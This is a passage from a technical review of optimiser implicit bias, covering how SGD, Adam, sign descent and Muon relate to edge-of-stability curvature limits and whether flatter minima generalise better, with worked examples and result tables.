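These fluctuations lower curvature through the cubic term of the loss, as the oscillations at the edge of stability do. In each direction, the average extra gradient is half the variance times the gradient of the curvature in that direction. Adding up the directions gives

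(ηδ²/4) ∇tr(H)

SGD with label noise therefore drifts along the minimiser manifold toward a smaller Hessian trace. This drift does not depend on the edge of stability and occurs even when the step size is arbitrarily small.

The loss ½(1 − xy)² confirms the calculation. A gradient descent step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η²n², where n is the error. With label noise, n² averages about δ² on the curve of minima, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step. If δ = 1, it halves in about 7,000 steps at η = 0.01 and about 700,000 steps at η = 0.001. Full-batch gradient descent would stop at (4, 0.25) at either step size, but SGD with label noise continues toward (1, 1).

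Li and colleagues review how the theory developed. Blanc, Gupta, Valiant and Valiant showed in 2020 that SGD with label noise leaves a point on the manifold unless the trace is at a local minimum there. Damian, Ma and Lee extended the result in 2021 to more general losses and to momentum with a constant step size. The same year, Li, Wang and Arora analyzed the drift over its full duration and for other kinds of noise.

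Their tool is now called a slow stochastic differential equation, a differential equation with a random term. SGD needs on the order of 1/η steps to reach the manifold and 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance along it. Ordinary stochastic equations for SGD are accurate only for the shorter period. The slow equation leaves out the fast motion across the valley and tracks only the position on the manifold. It has a random part, caused by noise along the manifold, and a steady drift, caused by fluctuations across it. Under label noise, the random part vanishes because the noise covariance δ²H is zero in flat directions.

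### When noise favours sharper solutions

The drift toward a smaller trace depends on the noise being equal in every output. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* shows what happens otherwise, using a deep linear network with several outputs. Its analysis assumes that SGD with a small step approximately minimises

L + (η/4) E[‖g‖²]

where g is the gradient on a random batch. Where the full gradient is zero, the second term measures only gradient noise, so SGD chooses the global minimum with the least noise.

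An output's sensitivity is the average squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights. Near a good fit, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, is the sum of the sensitivities. The gradient noise is the same sum with each sensitivity multiplied by that output's label-noise variance. If the variances are equal, minimising the noise also minimises the trace. If one output is much noisier, SGD lowers that output's sensitivity even when the other sensitivities rise by more and the trace increases.

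A two-layer network that should reproduce its two inputs shows the trade-off. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the labels have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 10:

| | Flattest solution | Solution with least gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the quiet output | 4 | 15.8 |
| Sensitivity of the noisy output | 4 | 3.0 |
| Hessian trace | 8 | 18.7 |
| Gradient noise | 404 | 313 |

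By the paper's formula, the selected solution's trace is 2.3 times the smallest possible with two layers and 4.3 times with five. The final trace does not depend on the starting weights, so training on the same task can increase sharpness from a flat start and reduce it from a sharp one.

In the linear network, switching to full-batch descent during training stopped the sharpening, so mini-batch noise was the cause. Sharpness also increased with noise imbalance in a fully connected network, a recurrent network and a transformer. The paper suggests that the same mechanism may sharpen language models, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns, but it does not test this on a large model.

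This result is consistent with the label-noise theorems, because in their simplest setting the network has one output, so the noise cannot be uneven across outputs. But it does show that SGD does not always favor flat minima, even when it is stable and the step size is small.

### Why Adam's penalty contains a square root

Adam also drifts along the manifold under label noise. Li and colleagues prove that it settles where it can no longer reduce

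tr(Diag(H)^½) = Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ

This is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. SGD reduces the sum of the entries themselves.

The square root comes from the preconditioner. On the manifold, the average gradient is zero, so Adam's running average ν measures only noise. The noise in weight i has variance δ²Hᵢᵢ, so νᵢ settles there and the step size for that weight is η/(δ√Hᵢᵢ). Repeating the calculation for SGD with these step sizes gives fluctuations of variance

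ηδ/(2√Hᵢᵢ)

for weight i, so weights with high curvature fluctuate less. The average extra gradient is half the sum of these variances, each multiplied by ∇Hᵢᵢ. Since ∇√H equals ∇H/(2√H), it simplifies to

(ηδ/2) ∇ Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ

On the xy loss, the penalty is |x| + |y|, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (4, 0.25). The trace is 2 and 16.06 at the same points, so both optimisers prefer (1, 1). They can disagree when there are more ways to distribute the curvature. Suppose two solutions have diagonal Hessians, one with entries 9 and 0 and the other with entries 4 and 4:

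| Diagonal entries | Trace (SGD) | Sum of square roots (Adam) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

SGD is biased toward the second solution and Adam toward the first, which is more than twice as sharp, because Adam's penalty is lower when curvature is concentrated in a few weights. This may explain why Marjankowska and colleagues found Adam's sharpest direction confined to about ten weights in mini-batch training but not in full-batch training. However, their runs had no added label noise, so the theory doesn't directly cover them.

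Dividing the step by ν to the power p turns SGD's penalty on Hᵢᵢ into a penalty on Hᵢᵢ to the power 1 − p. Adam has p = ½, so it penalizes the square root of Hᵢᵢ. If Adam's constant ε is much larger than the noisy gradients, it fixes the step sizes, and the penalty is again a multiple of the trace of H.

### Sparse solutions and low-rank solutions

Whether Adam's penalty helps depends on the problem. Li and colleagues first tested it on a diagonal linear network, which predicts a target from d inputs using the coefficients ŵᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where u and v are the trainable weights. With inputs of ±1, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 4uᵢ² and 4vᵢ². At the best solutions, at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero, so up to a constant SGD's penalty is

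Σᵢ |ŵᵢ|

and Adam's is

Σᵢ √|ŵᵢ|

Both penalties favour sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, but Adam's does so more strongly. SGD's penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and also for (½, ½), whereas Adam's is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second.

The experiment used 10,000 coefficients, of which 50 were nonzero. Adam's test loss fell abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples. SGD's loss fell gradually as the number of examples grew, so SGD needed more data to recover the coefficients.

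The experiment also included a version that divides by ν to the power 0.01. Its penalty is almost identical to SGD's, yet it recovered the coefficients as abruptly as Adam did. The exact form of the penalty therefore can't fully explain the difference from SGD.

Adam did worse in the second test, deep matrix factorisation. The network is a product of two or five weight matrices that must recover a low-rank matrix (one with few independent rows) from a limited number of linear measurements. Adam lowered Σ√Hᵢᵢ sharply, but the trace stayed high, and its test error was higher than SGD's although their training errors were similar. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work by Gatmiry and co-authors shows that reducing the trace in this problem favours low-rank matrices.

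The difference arises partly because rotating the coordinates of weight space leaves the trace of the Hessian unchanged but changes the sum of the square roots of its diagonal entries. Adam's penalty therefore depends on how the curvature is distributed among individual weights. This is useful when the right answer has many zero coefficients, but not necessarily when it is a low-rank matrix, which may have no zero entries.

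The theorem assumes that the minimisers form a smooth manifold near the starting point and that the step size η is small. The proof also requires 1 − β2 to shrink in proportion to η², so that ν changes about as slowly as the weights drift. Momentum does not affect the result as long as β1 is at most some fixed value below 1, such as 0.9. The error bound shrinks only as η to the power ¼, and the theory does not cover weight decay.

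### Does Adam escape sharp minima more slowly?

An older argument compares how long SGD and Adam take to escape a minimum. It treats the optimiser as a particle in a valley, shaken by noise until it crosses the edge. An optimiser that escapes sharp valleys quickly will spend more time in flat ones. According to Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Zhou and colleagues and Xie and colleagues calculated escape times using stochastic differential equations for both optimisers, and predicted that SGD would generalise better.

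The label-noise calculation shows how Adam could be slower to leave a steep valley. The variance of SGD's fluctuations does not depend on curvature. If each direction involves one weight, the variance of Adam's fluctuations is ten times smaller in a direction with curvature 100 than in one with curvature 1, so Adam reaches the valley's edge less often. This is only an intuition, since escape also depends on rare large steps, which the variance does not describe.

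The argument depends heavily on its model of the noise. According to Cattaneo and Shigida, analyses of this type typically let β1 and β2 approach 1 as the step size shrinks, but in practice both are fixed. Andreyev and Beneventano object that such equations usually keep only the average Hessian, omitting the differences in curvature between batches that determine when SGD becomes unstable. Wide networks pose a further problem because their minima can form one connected manifold. An optimiser can then move from a sharp minimum to a flat one without crossing a barrier, so the time needed to climb out of a valley is no longer the relevant quantity.

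Nor can escape times be the whole reason for Adam's sharper solutions, since the gap between Adam and momentum also appears in full-batch training.

### Batch size can reverse the effect of β2

Cattaneo and Shigida analysed Adam during ordinary training, before it reaches the manifold. They extended their earlier full-batch calculation with Klusowski, in which Adam's default settings favour larger gradients, to mini-batches by averaging over all orders in which the examples can appear. The resulting penalty on ‖∇L‖₁ has the strength

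β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2) + C·(B/b)

The first two terms are the full-batch result. In the last term, b is the batch size and C depends on β1 and β2. B is the simple noise scale, the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When b = B, the noise in a batch gradient is about as large as the gradient itself.

With β1 = 0.9, the formula predicts that the effect of raising β2 from 0.9 toward 1 reverses at a batch size of about 2B: raising β2 weakens the pull toward small gradients in much larger batches and strengthens it in much smaller ones. With β2 fixed at 0.999, the effect of β1 reverses at a batch size of about B, and a larger β1 helps in large batches but hurts in small ones. The analysis supports the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for small batches, and nearly equal values of β1 and β2 for large ones.

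Cattaneo and Shigida tested the prediction on a small transformer trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted. With small batches, increasing β2 mostly improved the best validation score, but the effect gradually reversed as the batch size grew. They also used AdamW to train a language model with 280 million weights on about 25 billion tokens, without repeating any data. After training, they measured how far the validation loss could rise when every weight moved by a small fixed amount. This measure of sharpness showed the same reversal.

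The theory is less precise than its formula suggests. It keeps only the leading noise terms, dropping several judged minor or neutral, and replaces each weight's separate noise level with a single average.

It does not fully explain the earlier conflict over β2 either, because the Wide ResNet reached flatter solutions with a larger β2 even with full batches, where the theory predicts the opposite.

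### Which result applies when

The analyses cover different stages of training and different measures of curvature:

| Analysis | When it applies | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear stability of SGD | Near a minimum that fits every example | Excludes minima whose curvature varies between examples |
| Batch Sharpness | Once SGD with a constant step reaches its limit | Holds raw sharpness below 2/η |
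| Label noise, SGD | On the manifold, over about 1/η² steps | Reduces the Hessian trace |
| Uneven label noise, SGD | At the minima of a deep linear network, with small steps | Can raise the trace |
| Label noise, Adam | On the manifold, with β2 very close to 1 | Reduces Σ√Hᵢᵢ |
| Cattaneo and Shigida, Adam | Stable training, over about 1/η steps | Favours smaller or larger gradients, depending on b, β1 and β2 |

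For SGD with evenly distributed noise, the results agree that smaller batches favor flatter minima. Smaller batches lower the level at which sharpness settles, and their extra noise strengthens the drift toward a smaller Hessian trace. The first effect comes from a stability limit, which tightens as the step size grows and has no effect on a run that stays below it. The second comes from label-noise drift, which continues at any step size but takes much longer at small ones.

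For Adam, a larger effect of noise doesn't reliably lower raw sharpness. The label-noise penalty can favour a sharper solution if its curvature is concentrated in a few weights, and the effect of noise earlier in training depends on β1 and β2.

Developers usually train large language models with mini-batches and an adaptive optimiser, often close to its stability limit. None of these theories covers that combination. In the experiments on ResNet-50 and transformers, smaller batches keep Adam's preconditioned sharpness below its full-batch threshold, but no equivalent of Batch Sharpness yet predicts where it will settle. Andreyev and colleagues list extending their analysis to Adam and AdamW as future work.

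## Do Muon and sign-based methods obey a curvature limit too?

In full-batch training, sign descent and Muon obey a limit like 2/η, but it applies to curvature relative to each method's measure of step length. Muon also approaches this limit when it trains a language model on mini-batches. The limit does not guarantee low raw sharpness.

### Describing an optimiser by its norm

A gradient descent step is the solution to a small trade-off. With g for the gradient at the current weights w, the new weights v minimise

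g · (v − w) + ‖v − w‖²/(2η)

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, and the second penalises the size of the step. If ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the solution is v = w − ηg. A different norm, or way of measuring size, gives a different optimiser. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw et al., 2026) studies this family of optimisers.

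Suppose the size of a step is the largest change to any single weight. Moving the other weights just as far then costs nothing extra, so the best step moves every weight by the same amount:

w → w − η‖g‖₁ sign(g)

Dropping the factor ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries) gives sign descent, w → w − η sign(g). This is the same as RMSProp with β2 = 0 and Adam with β1 = β2 = 0, both with ε = 0.

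Muon, which Jordan and co-authors introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Muon sets all the singular values of the gradient to 1 and moves the layer by −ηUVᵀ. If the gradient is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the first diagonal weight a thousand times farther than the second, while Muon moves both by η. The matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value in any layer. In practice, Muon also uses momentum and approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

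### Generalised sharpness

Islamov and colleagues define the generalised sharpness as the highest curvature along any step of size 1:

S = max dᵀHd over all d with ‖d‖ = 1

With the Euclidean norm, this is the largest eigenvalue of H, the ordinary sharpness. With the norm ‖d‖² = dᵀPd, it is the preconditioned sharpness, by the same change of variables used for frozen Adam.

The reason for the 2/η threshold is an exact formula for the change in loss over one step:

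−η(1 − ½ηD)‖g‖*²

The dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest first-order change in the loss that a step of size 1 can produce. For sign descent it is ‖g‖₁, and for Muon it is the sum of the gradient's singular values. D is the average curvature along the step, relative to the step's squared size. The loss falls if and only if D is below 2/η. If the Hessian hardly changes during the step, D cannot exceed S, so the loss falls whenever S is below 2/η.

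On the loss ½(1 − xy)², the generalised sharpness for steps measured by their largest entry is (|x| + |y|)² at any minimum, which gives 4 at (1, 1) and 18.06 at (4, 0.25). Both values are exactly twice tr(Q̂), the quantity that RMSProp's oscillation penalises. In general, this sharpness is at most 2tr(Q̂), because H ⪯ 2Q̂ and dᵀQ̂d is at most tr(Q̂) when no entry of d exceeds 1 in absolute value. So the curvature that limits sign descent is closely related to the curvature that RMSProp reduces.

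Sign descent and Muon leave out the factor ‖g‖*, so their effective step size is η/‖g‖* and their condition is

S/‖g‖* < 2/η

The highest stable S therefore rises and falls with the gradient. Once the weights oscillate, the gradients grow, which can make the method stable again without moving it to a flatter region, much as RMSProp restabilizes when ν grows. Muon's steps also cannot grow with the gradient. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) tracked the first 50 steps of training at high learning rates. SGD's weights and gradients blew up, while Muon's gradients stayed under control and its weights grew slowly.

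### How close the methods stayed to 2/η

Islamov and colleagues trained every network with full batches and without momentum. They trained the image networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error, and a transformer on a small Shakespeare text with cross-entropy.

| Method | Networks | Generalised sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Fully connected, convolutional | At 2/η |
| Sign descent with the factor ‖g‖₁ | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer, ResNet-20, VGG-11 | At 2/η or slightly above |
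| Block descent, which updates only the layer with the largest gradient | Fully connected, convolutional | At 2/η |
| Spectral descent (Muon's step with the factor ‖g‖*) | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer, ResNet-20, VGG-11 | At 2/η or slightly above |
| Sign descent | Small image network | At 2/η after dividing by ‖g‖* |
| Spectral descent without the factor | Convolutional | At 2/η after dividing by ‖g‖* |

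These values are estimates, because finding the worst direction exactly is computationally intractable for most norms. The team ran a search from several random starting points and kept the highest result. For sign descent, a single starting point generally gave too low a value, but the estimate stabilized as they added more.

Some of the excess over 2/η comes from choosing a new worst direction at every step. When several directions are unstable and their curvatures fluctuate, the highest curvature at any moment is above average. Islamov and colleagues took the worst direction at step 1,000 and measured the curvature along it over the next steps. This curvature stayed much closer to 2/η than the generalised sharpness did.

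They also repeated the test of switching from the real loss to its quadratic approximation. With spectral descent on a convolutional network, the two versions agreed before the edge of stability, and the quadratic version diverged soon after it. Under sign descent with the factor ‖g‖₁, a network's outputs began to oscillate around step 300, although the generalised sharpness did not reach 2/η until about step 450. When started from this period, the quadratic version oscillated without diverging. Nobody has yet explained this early oscillation, which does not occur in ordinary gradient descent.

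### One method with several edges

On a quadratic with curvature above 2/η, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point. For other norms, Islamov and colleagues proved that every run converges if S is below 2/η, but above 2/η they proved only that some starting point leads to divergence.

Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) showed in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that the stronger statement is false in general. Among smooth norms, only those of the form √(dᵀPd), which are the norms of plain and preconditioned gradient descent, have a single sharp threshold on every quadratic.

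Their simplest counterexample has two weights and the norm

‖x‖² = √(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) + (x₁² + x₂²)/√2

The Hessian has 5/(2√2) on the diagonal and −1/(2√2) off the diagonal. Relative to this norm, the curvature is 1.5 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1), so S = 1.5 and the step-size threshold is 4/3. At η = 1.6, each step multiplies points along (1, −1) by −1.4 and points along (1, 1) by −0.6.

With ordinary gradient descent, a run started near (1, 1) would still diverge, because its small component along (1, −1) would grow until it dominated. In this norm, each update turns nearby points toward the line through (1, 1) and cuts their relative deviation to about a third, so they converge. For step sizes between 4/3 and 2, about a third of starting directions converge and the rest diverge. Zaika and Shumaylov constructed other two-weight examples with any number of such thresholds, and examples where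 some runs converge at step sizes arbitrarily far above 2/S.

A generalised sharpness above 2/η is therefore weaker evidence of divergence than a raw sharpness above 2/η is for gradient descent. Runs from some open set of starting points always diverge, but runs from other points may not. Muon seems less likely to avoid divergence in this way than the examples suggest. The main theorems do not apply to the spectral norm because it is not smooth, but a separate result covers full-rank matrices. It shows that a line of this kind starts to attract nearby points only at the step size where motion along it begins to diverge, so the mechanism that kept runs from diverging in the example does not work for these matrices.

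### Muon in language-model pretraining

In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights with mini-batches. Muon updated the weight matrices, mostly without momentum, and AdamW updated the remaining weights. They tracked three quantities that all change at 2/η for gradient descent on a one-weight parabola.

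In four runs of the 130-million-weight model, with peak learning rates from 0.02 to 0.12, the generalised sharpness divided by ‖g‖\* approached 2/η while the learning rate was constant. This part of the full-batch result still holds.

The curvature along the actual step was much lower than the generalised sharpness and settled near a lower boundary, 2ρ/η. Here ρ is the fraction of the best possible first-order decrease in the loss that a mini-batch step achieves on average. It is 1 with full batches and exact steps. When the curvature equals 2ρ/η, an average step leaves the loss unchanged. In the four runs, the median curvature was 3.7% to 6.2% below this boundary.

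The median cosine between successive steps was between −0.048 and −0.032, while full-batch RMSProp gives nearly −1, meaning each step almost reverses the last. Most of the difference seems to come from batch noise. In a tiny transformer, directions computed from independent batches at the same weights were also almost perpendicular, with small positive average cosines. Successive training steps had slightly negative cosines more than 99% of the time, so a weak tendency to reverse remains. Larger batches strengthened this tendency. With momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was +0.71, yet the curvature along the step still stayed near its boundary.

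The curvature along the step, divided by ‖g‖*, does not determine the cosine between successive steps. For a quadratic loss on a 3-by-3 matrix, with curvature 1 in every direction and a diagonal gradient g, a Muon step subtracts η from each positive diagonal entry of g. If the entries are all 0.8η, all three change sign and the next step exactly reverses this one, so the cosine is −1. If they are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, only the first changes sign and the cosine is +1/3. The curvature along the step, divided by ‖g‖*, is 1.25/η in both cases.

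Chen and colleagues then changed the learning rate partway through training. At step 4,000 of the 22-million-weight model, they measured the effect of a single Muon step at three rates:

| Learning rate | Curvature along the step | Boundary 2ρ/η | Average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17.18 | 34.45 | −0.020 |
| 0.04 (unchanged) | 17.17 | 17.23 | −0.0003 |
| 0.08 | 16.96 | 8.61 | +0.152 |

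Doubling the learning rate raised the loss at first, but that branch ended with the lowest validation loss. In the same experiment on the 130-million-weight model, the curvature was 88% above its boundary just after the doubling and within 1% of it after 1,000 steps. This resembles how gradient descent recovers after a change of step size, but here larger gradients alone could explain the return to the boundary, without any flattening.

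### Why one study finds Muon above the threshold

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*. They trained a fully connected tanh network on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images with full batches. Muon, with momentum of 0.9, stayed above the threshold that holds for Adam without diverging, while Adam and RMSProp settled around or slightly above their own thresholds.

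They measured preconditioned sharpness, not generalised sharpness. They wrote each Muon step as a preconditioner applied to the momentum and rebuilt that preconditioner at every step. The threshold for preconditioned sharpness assumes that the preconditioner changes slowly, and Muon's does not. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) makes the related point that Muon changes the norm and is not a linear preconditioner.

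The difference shows up on a loss equal to half the sum of the squared entries of a 2-by-2 matrix. Suppose the matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, zeros elsewhere, and η = 1, so the threshold 2/η is 2. The preconditioner equals the gradient here, with diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, so the preconditioned sharpness is 100. With the preconditioner frozen, the small entry would go from 0.01 to −0.99 and then to about 98. Muon also takes it to −0.99, but the next step brings it back to 0.01. The generalised sharpness is 2, which gives 1.98 when divided by ‖g‖* = 1.01, just below the threshold. The loss falls from 0.50005 to 0.49005 on Muon's first step.

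The ordering of the two measures follows from the form of Muon's preconditioner. If M is the matrix that Muon orthogonalises, the implied preconditioner is (MMᵀ)^½. The size it assigns to a step D is at most the largest singular value of D times the square root of the sum of M's singular values. So if the orthogonalisation is exact, preconditioned sharpness is never lower than generalised sharpness divided by that sum. Čović and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the other two papers. It does not confirm them, because Čović and colleagues did not measure generalised sharpness, and nobody has derived the threshold for that measure for Muon with momentum.

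Sign descent has the same problem. Islamov and colleagues trained a network with RMSProp and found that preconditioned sharpness settled at 2/η only when β2 was close to 1, and was far higher when β2 was small.

### A limit in one norm and sharpness in another

Generalised sharpness for sign descent or Muon is always at least as large as raw sharpness, because a step of Euclidean length 1 has size at most 1 in either method's norm. So when Islamov and colleagues found raw sharpness far below 2/η in ResNet-20 and VGG-11, that did not show the solutions were flat. One VGG-11 run used a step size of 0.0000001, which puts the threshold at 20 million, so raw sharpness could be large and still be far below it.

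Raw sharpness can also differ greatly between problems with the same generalised sharpness. Consider a linear layer trained with squared error, with at least as many outputs as inputs. Its raw sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance matrix, while its generalised sharpness under Muon's norm is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Inputs with variance 100 along a single direction give a raw sharpness of 100, and inputs with variance 1 along each of 100 directions give a raw sharpness of 1, but the generalised sharpness is 100 in both cases. Muon's step-size limit is therefore the same for both, while gradient descent's is a hundred times stricter for the first.

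For the normalised methods people use, even the limit on generalised sharpness changes with the gradient. An optimiser can therefore stay at its own edge of stability throughout training and still end in a sharp region.

Evidence on the sharpness of Muon's solutions is limited. Čović and colleagues tuned each optimiser for validation accuracy and used it to train a convolutional network 64 times on CIFAR-10. With a fixed learning rate, two versions of Muon ended with about the same raw sharpness as SGD and about half that of Adam. With a decaying rate, they ended between 4 and 15 times sharper than SGD, while Adam ended 35 times sharper. Weight decay differed between methods, and one version of Muon also rescales its weights, which alone can change raw sharpness.

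With a fixed learning rate, sharpness also correlated with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and validation accuracy) within each optimiser. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.69 for a sharpness measure that adjusts for the scale of the weights, and 0.27 to 0.49 for raw sharpness. The expected relationship did not appear when the learning rate decayed.

*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) finds lower curvature along Muon's updates than along Adam's throughout training. This is again curvature only in the directions each optimiser moves, and a network can be much sharper in directions the optimiser seldom uses.

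## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Flatter solutions generalise better in some settings, but sharpness alone is a poor predictor of generalisation. In small networks with one input variable, low sharpness provably prevents the network from fitting noise, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows. In larger networks, researchers have lowered sharpness without improving accuracy, and they have also improved accuracy in cases where sharpness rose. The best-understood differences in how Adam and SGD generalise do not depend on curvature.

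### How sharpness limits the learned function

The stability limit applies to the weights, but generalisation depends on the function that the weights compute. In 2021, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, connected the two for a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network computes a function f made of straight segments joined at kinks. They proved that if f fits the training data exactly, and SGD with step size η can settle there, then

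∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

Since f is straight between kinks, the integral is a sum over the kinks. Each kink contributes the size of its change in slope times the weight g at its position. The weight depends only on the training inputs. Its value at x is the smaller of two values of p²d√(1 + m²), one for the inputs to the left of x and one for those to the right. Here p is the share of the data on that side, d is the average distance of those inputs from x, and m is their average value.

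The proof combines the fact that a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is at most 2/η with the fact that any weights that compute f have a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f″|g. The loss ½(1 − xy)² shows where the second fact comes from. Its sharpness at a minimum is x² + y², which is at least 2|xy|. In a network, a neuron with incoming weight x and outgoing weight y adds a kink where the slope changes by |xy|. A network therefore cannot bend strongly in the middle of the data without making the loss sharp.

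Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and f has a single kink. The weight g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9, so the bound allows these changes in slope:

| Step size η | 1/η − ½ | Largest change at 0 | Largest change at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 68 | 55,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 8,700 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2,900 |

Larger step sizes force the function to be smoother in the middle of the data. They hardly constrain it near the edge, because a neuron that responds to only a few examples has little effect on the curvature of the loss. Stability does not limit how the network extrapolates beyond the outermost examples, because g is zero there.

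Mulayoff and colleagues also ran gradient descent until it neared a minimum, then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and the run ended at a different minimum with a smoother function, especially where g is large. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to several inputs. It proves that networks at stable minima can approximate any sufficiently smooth function, but also constructs a function that violates the stability condition at every step size.

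### Why a stable network cannot fit noise

Training labels usually contain errors, and a network that fits the labels exactly also fits the errors. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether gradient descent can produce such a network. The paper drops the assumption of an exact fit, and doing so adds a term to the bound that grows with the square root of the training loss.

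They then considered n evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so a function that passes through every label needs slopes of about σn, and its slope changes by about that much at most points. The total roughness is therefore proportional to σn². Stability caps the roughness at 1/η − ½, so gradient descent can settle at an exact fit only if the step size η shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

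For general data, Qiao and colleagues proved that the gap between training error and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), however many neurons the network has. The result holds only away from the edges of the data, where g is not too small. If the network also fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5). This is the best possible rate for functions with limited roughness. Methods that keep the network's features fixed can't do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case.

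In one experiment, a network with 100 neurons was trained to learn a tent-shaped function from 30 noisy points. With a step size of η = 0.4, gradient descent found a simple function with few kinks, and most of the neurons had their kinks outside the range of the data. With η = 0.01, it fitted the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because a very large step constrains the function too much to fit the tent. Training used no weight decay or early stopping, so this is the clearest case in which flatness itself prevents overfitting.

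### The guarantee decays with more inputs

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the result to d inputs spread uniformly over a ball. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to n^(−1/(2d+2)), so the gap still vanishes as n grows. They also proved that, in the worst case, it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving this lower bound takes 8 times as many examples with five inputs and 1,024 times as many with nineteen. For networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, the known upper bound on the gap is proportional to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples at any d.

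The guarantee decays because of the weight g. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and there are exponentially many directions in which a neuron can cut off a small cap that holds only a few examples. Such a neuron can have large weights and still add very little to the sharpness. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, and they observed it when they trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs, where the noise had variance 1. At η = 0.9 the sharpness hovered around the threshold of 2.2, but each neuron responded to at most about 10% of the examples. The network fitted the noise, and its mean squared distance from the true function was 1.105, compared with 0.055 for training with a small step and weight decay.

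The shape of the data can matter more than the number of inputs. In Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, the inputs lie on a few flat m-dimensional pieces of a larger space, and the guarantee depends on m instead of d. On a sphere, however, the guarantee disappears. For any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere, and any labels no larger than D, they construct a network with at most n neurons that fits every label at a sharpness of at most

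1 + (D² + 2)/n

With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable at any step size up to 1.99, even if the labels are random. Low sharpness therefore can't guarantee generalisation on every kind of data.

In experiments with 50 inputs and label noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere ended at a squared distance of 1.02 from the true function, which means it had memorised the noise. The distance was 0.07 for points from 20 straight lines. Gradient descent also took far longer to overfit on MNIST digits than on random Gaussian inputs. Real images lie close to low-dimensional pieces, which may be why flat solutions do better on them than the worst-case theory suggests. All these theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and squared error.

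### The same function can be sharp or flat

The best-known objection to flatness predates these theorems. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it cancels the change. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to make a minimum as sharp as they liked without changing the function the network computes.

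Take a network with two hidden neurons and no bias terms:

f(x) = v₁ max(w₁x, 0) + v₂ max(w₂x, 0)

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, it computes f(x) = |x| and fits the two examples (1, 1) and (−1, 1) exactly. Now multiply w₁ and w₂ by a positive number α and divide v₁ and v₂ by α. The function is still |x|. Each example activates one neuron, and its output has derivatives of size 1/α with respect to the incoming weight and α with respect to the outgoing one. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the sharpness is ½(α² + 1/α²):

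| α | Function | Sharpness | Stability limit on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \|x\| | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | \|x\| | 50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | \|x\| | 5,000 | 0.0004 |

All three networks make the same prediction on every input, so they generalise equally well. In general, the rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Dinh and colleagues also examined Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the size of the connected region where the error stays nearly constant. In a ReLU network this region has infinite volume around every minimum, so all minima are equally flat under this definition.

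Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) reply in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that these rescaled weights are artificial and that SGD would be unlikely to reach them. This is less convincing for adaptive methods, because on the xy loss, RMSProp's step sizes make the unbalanced minimum at (4, 0.25) stable, while gradient descent with a moderate step would diverge there.

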